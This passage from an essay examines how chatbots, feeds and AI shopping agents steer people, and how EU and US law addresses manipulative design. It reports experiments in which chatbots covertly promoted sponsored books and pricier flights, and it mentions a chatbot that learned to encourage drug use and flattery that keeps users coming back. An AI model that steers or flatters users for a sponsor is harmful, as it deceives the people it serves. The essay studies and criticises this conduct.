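The model fits subscriptions badly, because nobody is bidding for a forecast of what subscribers to an ad-free plan will do. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) calls advertising one pillar of its business, alongside subscriptions, services for companies and usage fees. But if flattery makes people want to come back, as Cheng and colleagues found, it may also keep them subscribed. Subscribers can at least cancel if they can tell that the advice is bad.

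### Sponsored suggestions

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when money influences a chatbot's answers. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

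| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

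The accuracy figure is the average share of the books participants named as promoted that actually were promoted, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. When the chatbot promoted books without a label, only 22 per cent of participants said they had noticed any steering.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Nearly all of the effect came from telling the model to persuade. ChatGPT's ads, as OpenAI describes them, are closer to the second row than the third, so the experiment shows how much depends on keeping ads separate from answers. It is not evidence that ChatGPT's users already choose sponsored products at these rates.

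Labels did little good, since the difference between 61.2 and 55.5 per cent could easily be due to chance. This fits the earlier experiments on disclosed defaults. Readers learn from a label that someone paid to promote a product, but not that the chatbot has just described the other four books in a flat or discouraging way. Such descriptions were more closely associated with successful persuasion than praise for the sponsored book was. The models seldom made outright false claims, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites another study, in which people often missed personalised ads inside chatbot replies and trusted the chatbot less once it disclosed them.

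Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. About a third kept it, and the share did not differ significantly between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. That may be too strong, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book they had just chosen. The researchers then explained the trick, named the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. Among participants the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it before. This is a small, practical version of Christman's test, and most of the people who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning how they had come to choose it.

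Chatbots can steer people into paying more than they need to. In a study of 23 leading models, most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently prompted them to. A follow-up paper, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), found that a short request for a comparison table stopped the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table puts the alternatives side by side, which makes it harder to undersell them, but only users who suspect something will think to ask for one.

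### When the assistant does the buying

In these experiments, the user still made the final choice, but an assistant that buys things for her can make that choice itself. Salvi and colleagues cite figures suggesting that about 23 per cent of American consumers made a purchase with AI's help in December 2025, although in most cases the AI presumably only gave advice. If a user tells an assistant to book a flight and it picks the sponsored one, it has acted against her preferences without changing them or her beliefs about flights. Sharma and colleagues' definition covers this, because it includes actions that others take on a person's behalf.

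A user is better protected from sellers who pay to influence an assistant when her request is specific. If she asks for "the cheapest direct flight that lands before noon", she can check the result in a minute. A request for "a nice present for my sister" is harder to check, and people are more likely to delegate this kind of task because they don't know what they want. The assistant then has to fill in her vague preferences, and a seller who pays for influence can help decide how.

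Sellers can also influence the assistant. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI models shop in a mock online store. The models' choices depended on where a product appeared on the page, and small changes to a product's description could greatly increase its share of sales. The models tended to be less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored", unlike most of the human shoppers studied by Salvi and colleagues. An assistant may therefore resist some sales tactics better than its user would, but be swayed by others that the user would never see.

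Purchases also leave records. Suppose the assistant sends the user's sister a sponsored candle, and the sister thanks the user politely. If the assistant logs this as a success, it may suggest candles again at Christmas, and the user, with no better idea, may agree. After a few years, her purchase history will suggest that she likes giving candles. She may even have come to like it, although the first candle reflected only that she was busy that afternoon.

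## Private power, public authority and the law

An assistant that steers one person towards scented candles has little power, but the company that runs it may advise hundreds of millions of people. By changing the assistant's settings, the company could favour a shop, a newspaper or a political party. Who should hold such power, and who can hold them to account, therefore matters to the people as a whole as well as to each user. This is a question of collective self-government, meaning how a people makes and contests the rules and powers it lives under.

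### Power in kind hands

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. He imagines a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because he can live as he likes only while the master stays in a good mood, and he has every reason to keep the master happy.

Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere, at will, in choices the other could otherwise make. He counts manipulation as interference, including covert ways of shaping people's beliefs or desires, so his theory can cover a company that runs a feed as well as a slave-owner.

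In 2014, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described how a social network could use such a power to help its preferred candidate, by urging only that candidate's supporters to vote. Suppose a company sends such a message to 2 million likely supporters in one state, and their turnout rises by 0.39 percentage points, as it did in Facebook's 2010 experiment. About 7,800 more people would vote. Even if a fifth of them voted for the opponent, the company's candidate would gain a net total of about 4,700 votes, enough to decide a close election.

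There is no evidence that any company has done this. On Pettit's view, the power is objectionable anyway, because voters depend on the company's goodwill and have no way to check it.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer disagrees. He imagines a gentle giant who could subdue a whole village but prefers to live alone in the hills. Since the giant will almost certainly never bother the villagers, Kramer thinks they are hardly less free than if he didn't exist. This is a good objection to worrying about every power that someone might conceivably abuse, but it applies less well to platforms, which already arrange what their users see all day and earn money by doing so. Kramer is right, though, that the size of the power matters. A company that can shift opinions by a tenth of a standard deviation has much less power over people than an insurer that can switch off their cars.

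Pettit accepts interference when the person subject to it controls its terms. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he describes a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the man asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes, but on terms the man set and can change. A feed that stops at eleven because the woman in the bedtime case asked it to is like that friend. If it stopped because the company had decided she needed more sleep, she would be subject to the company's will, even though she would get the same amount of sleep.

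### Who decides who decides?

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff asks three questions about power over information: who knows, who decides, and who decides who decides? She answers that the companies know, the market decides, and the struggle among the companies settles who gets to decide. In her 2022 article, she adds a question before these three, about what anyone may know at all, and stresses that nobody elected these companies to govern.

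The questions help compare a company's feed with a nudge that a government has written into law. Britain, for example, requires employers to enrol most workers in a pension automatically.

| Question | Britain's pension default | A company's video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows? | Anyone can read the law and the minimum contribution | The company; each user sees only their own feed |
| Who decides? | Parliament and ministers | Managers and engineers, mostly by choosing what the software maximises |
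| Who decides who decides? | Voters | Shareholders or a founder, within whatever limits the law sets |

A worker who thinks the minimum contribution is too high can opt out, complain to her representative, join a campaign or vote for a party that promises to repeal the law. A user who dislikes a feed's ranking can also complain. Companies sometimes respond, as X did when it raised the weight on replies to friends, but she has no procedure for making them respond. Publishing the ranking formula helps outsiders criticise it but gives them no say in it.

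Many government nudges are less open than the pension law. An official who tests two versions of a tax letter doesn't ask parliament first, and the recipients rarely know they are in a trial. Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle requires only that the government be willing to defend such a policy openly. Pettit would add that citizens need a real chance to challenge it, or the state dominates them as well. The argument for public steering is therefore that citizens can control it, but under some governments they barely can.

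### Leaving, competition and the state

Defenders of the platforms point out that users can leave, which citizens of a state can't easily do. In *Exit Left* (2017), the political theorist Robert Taylor argues more generally that people who can leave easily have less to fear from private power, so competitive markets can serve Pettit's ideal. This argument works well for a video service with several close rivals but badly for a social network, because a user who leaves alone loses touch with her friends. The study of students on TikTok showed that many people stay in a network they wish nobody used. Leaving also achieves little if every rival ranks posts in the same way for the same advertisers.

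Competition is also limited because customers leave a company only over things they notice, such as a higher price. Most customers in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment didn't notice the chatbot's covert steering, so they had no reason to shop elsewhere.

The third reply, which deserves the most weight, is that states abuse these tools too. Zuboff herself writes that China has developed digital methods of authoritarian rule since at least 2010 and exported them to dozens of countries. She adds that both democratic and illiberal governments rely on the companies' data, and she fears that state and corporate power will fuse. AFP's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026) reports a similar warning from the UN's human rights chief, who said in November that power over AI lies with a few tech barons.

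A government that takes power from platform companies may keep it for itself. A regulator that could tell a platform which opinions to promote would hold the power that Zittrain described. This risk is a reason to prefer laws that regulate methods, such as hidden fees or endless scrolling, rather than what a feed should lead people to think, and to let courts review how officials apply them.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

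Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains the most direct attempt to outlaw manipulation by software. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and require a separate assessment of each case, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

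Article 5(1)(a) covers an AI system if three things are true:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distortion of behaviour.** The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
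3. **Significant harm.** This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The law firm Arthur Cox stresses that the ban covers only systems that meet all of these conditions.

The EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can cover software that learned to manipulate people by itself, although the word seems to require human intent. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the first proposal covered only subliminal techniques and intended changes in behaviour. The final text added manipulation and deception, and made a harmful effect sufficient even if nobody intended it. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, as summarised by DLA Piper (2025), also don't require anyone to have intended to deceive, as long as the system uses manipulative techniques. The ban can therefore apply to the chatbot in Williams and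 colleagues' experiment, which learned from users' ratings to encourage drug use.

The second condition requires a court to decide what a person would have done without the system, which nobody can observe. This is the baseline problem from the technical literature. The European Commission places lawful persuasion outside the ban, and Inside Privacy reports that the Commission's guidelines describe personalised advertisements as not inherently manipulative. Under the guidelines, harm includes psychological and financial damage as well as physical injury, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable its victims are.

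Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but doesn't mention an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret both provisions.

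The three test cases fare as follows under Article 5(1)(a):

| Condition | Pension default | Missed bedtime | New activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system | No, if it is just a form | Yes | Yes |
| Banned technique | No: the default is in plain view | Arguable: autoplay is obvious, but the ranking may exploit her weak moments | Unlikely if the clips were accurate; arguable if they misled her |
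| Distorted behaviour | Perhaps, for workers who never open the form | Doubtful: she knows what she is doing | Hard to prove, since nobody knows what she would have become |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Not from one night; possibly from years of lost sleep | None that she recognises |

In the bedtime case, much depends on the word "informed". The woman knows what time it is, how autoplay works and that she will be tired tomorrow. Her problem is self-control, not the lack of understanding that the provision addresses. If she were fourteen, a regulator could instead argue under Article 5(1)(b) that the feed exploited her age, but the regulator would still have to prove significant harm.

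The pension case changes too if an AI system sets the rate. Suppose a provider's software treats Maya's credit-card debt as a sign that she won't look at her pension, and sets her rate at 12 per cent because that earns the provider more. This might exploit an economic situation within the meaning of Article 5(1)(b). Overpaying into her own pension while her debts grow might or might not count as significant harm.

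The activist has almost no protection under either provision. The ban concerns distorted decisions and the damage they do, so a feed can change what someone wants to any extent without breaking it, provided the change does no significant harm. There is a good case for allowing such changes, since prohibiting them would require officials to judge which convictions are a citizen's own.

### Europe's rules on feeds

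Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is broader. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, and it applies even without significant harm. But it covers only platforms, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it excludes conduct already subject to EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection, so it doesn't cover much of what platforms do to sell things.

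Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user. Meta did so, but its apps switched back to the profiled feed when users reopened them. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feed easy to reach and to respect users' choice of it. Meta said it would appeal. The court treated the resetting as a manipulative design in its own right, which makes sense given how strongly defaults affect people. An unprofiled feed may still disappoint those who choose it. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, exposed people to more untrustworthy sources.

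Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" that their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission has used these duties against TikTok. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that features such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the Commission's account "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The fine could be up to 6 per cent of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance met its reported target of $186 billion in sales for 2025.

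The Commission issued more preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November, on what it calls rabbit holes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness or body image. Officials told reporters that, as far as they knew, no regulator had previously taken enforcement action against a major platform's engagement-based recommender. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) adds that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, but that the Commission believes it didn't analyse them properly.

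Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings also matter for other large platforms with similar feeds. The findings are not final, so TikTok can still contest the evidence.

The DSA's duties suit the evidence about feeds better than the AI Act does. A feed's effects on the average user are small and hard to prove in an individual case, but regulators can apply the DSA without finding a person the feed has harmed. The duties also come closer to meeting Pettit's concern, because the company has to account for its power before anyone shows that the company has misused it.

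### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) presents the Act as a response to unfair practices online, though it would also cover physical shops. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final law came into force.

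Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with a website or app. A blacklist would prohibit ten tricks outright, such as sending fake notifications and making it deliberately complicated to refuse. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, and could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for certain breaches that affect people across the EU.

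Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a bill on children's safety online that the Commission published in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the new proposal's definition of a "transactional decision" would include continuing to use a service. Consumer law would then treat the woman's watching another clip at half past twelve as a choice that a trader can unfairly distort, even though she buys nothing.

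Her remedy would be modest. Article 17 lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive use, and would mostly require companies to let users turn them off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, finds this hard to accept. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted the features off unless users opted in.

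Many workers kept whichever pension option required no action, so this detail could matter more than the rest of the article. Autoplay may be different, because people encounter it every day and some will be annoyed enough to look for the switch. But an off switch helps least late at night, when the people who need it are already watching the next clip.

Experts also disagree about how the proposal treats vulnerable people. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the proposal refers to a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", a demanding test for someone who is merely lonely or tired. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but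 that the article on advertising doesn't include it.

### American settlements and verdicts

The United States has no general law against manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency, relies on older rules against unfair and deceptive practices and on a 2010 law about online subscriptions. In 2023 it sued Amazon for enrolling people in Prime without their clear consent and making it hard to leave. To cancel, customers had to go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

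Amazon settled in September 2025, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, to show a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy. The penalty was large for what Thaler and Sunstein call sludge. It was also a fairly easy kind of case, because customers lost a known amount of money and the company's own screens were the evidence. People who lose time to a feed have no bill or cancellation page to use as evidence.

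Lawsuits over addictive platforms face two more obstacles. The first is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs challenge the design of the product instead. The second is the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) protects a platform's choices about what to show under its own content standards. The court left open whether it also protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A company with what Zuboff calls "radical indifference" to content could therefore have a weaker defence, because a feed that doesn't reflect the company's views may have less claim to be speech.

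Plaintiffs began to win in 2026:

- **New Mexico.** On 24 March a jury found that Meta had broken state law thousands of times, with penalties of $375 million. In August the judge ordered another $567 million to address harm to young people. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that he also ordered warnings, restrictions on chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day. Meta disagrees with the verdict.
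- **Los Angeles.** A day later a second jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, in a verdict that a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) took as the end of the companies' "free rein". The damages were $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that both companies were appealing.
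- **The states' case.** On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures, which ended a federal trial in its second week. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) counts 47 states in the deal and ABC News 48, with a possible total of $18 billion. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms too weak. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the part that covered the 29 states in the federal case.

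The settlement is enormous for consumer law, but it equals between five and six weeks of Meta's 2024 revenue. It sets no precedent because the trial ended before a verdict. All these cases concern children, whose self-control courts already regard as immature. An adult who stays up too late on social media would have a much harder time persuading a jury that the decision wasn't hers.

### Four remedies

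Zuboff wants to abolish the trade in behavioural predictions because she thinks regulating its harms one by one leaves their cause in place. Abolition would remove a motive for those harms, whereas the laws above mostly forbid particular methods. Democracies already ban some markets completely, such as the market in human organs.

The scope of the ban is hard to define. A subscription video service sells no predictions, so it could keep its autoplay. A small website that depends on targeted advertisements could lose income, perhaps a lot, though it has never tried to change anyone's habits. The ban also wouldn't stop a chatbot from flattering its subscribers. Although it wouldn't end efforts to steer people, it would weaken one strong incentive for them, which may be worthwhile.

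In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein defends a broad moral right not to be manipulated. He argues that the law should enforce part of it, beginning with the worst cases, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that people never knowingly accepted. An advantage of a narrow legal right is that companies can tell in advance what it forbids.

However, a right narrow enough for that would cover little of what a feed does. A broad one would leave judges to choose between definitions of manipulation that philosophers have not reconciled, and politicians could use it against campaigns they dislike. Rights also depend on people knowing that someone has wronged them. Most of the bookshop customers didn't know, and the activist is glad about what happened to her.

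In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposes that companies that collect personal data owe duties of loyalty to their users. Doctors and lawyers know a great deal about their clients, who can't easily check their work, so the law requires them to act in their clients' interests. Balkin argues that these companies are in a similar position. He would hold them to lighter duties than a doctor's, but they could not invite people's trust and then use their data against them.

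Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it sued Amazon, and the legal scholar David Pozen criticised the idea that platforms should owe their users a duty of loyalty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that platforms make money by keeping users online and showing them advertisements, whereas doctors don't normally profit from holding their patients' attention. In their view, a strict duty of loyalty to users would therefore forbid the platforms' business model, and a weak one would make the companies look trustworthy without changing much. They also feared that the proposal would distract lawmakers from breaking up the largest firms.

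Balkin's answer to the point about shareholders is that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a new legal duty to users would take priority. The point about business models is harder to answer for a feed funded by advertisers than for an assistant that users pay for. A user who asks software to choose her flight or her sister's present is using it much like a hired agent, and its maker would still have a viable business if the software were barred from taking money from the airline.

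The fourth remedy is to let users control the ranking. Article 38 of the DSA is a small step. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed a bigger one, "middleware", in which independent companies would rank a platform's posts and each user would choose which company's ranking to use. Bluesky, a social network, already lets people choose among feeds that other users have built. This kind of control fits Pettit's drinks cupboard example well, since the user sets the terms.

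Most people leave settings alone. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made it hard to use a right to refuse and then blamed the law for the annoyance. Whether people choose their own settings may depend on how a company asks. Most participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment limited their own screen time when researchers offered them the option, so a platform that had to ask every new user about bedtimes and autoplay might get many more answers than one that hid the same controls in a menu.

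Even a user who answers every question controls only her own feed. Her settings wouldn't stop a company from sending a voting reminder only to one candidate's supporters, and if she lives in the state holding the election, the result affects her too.
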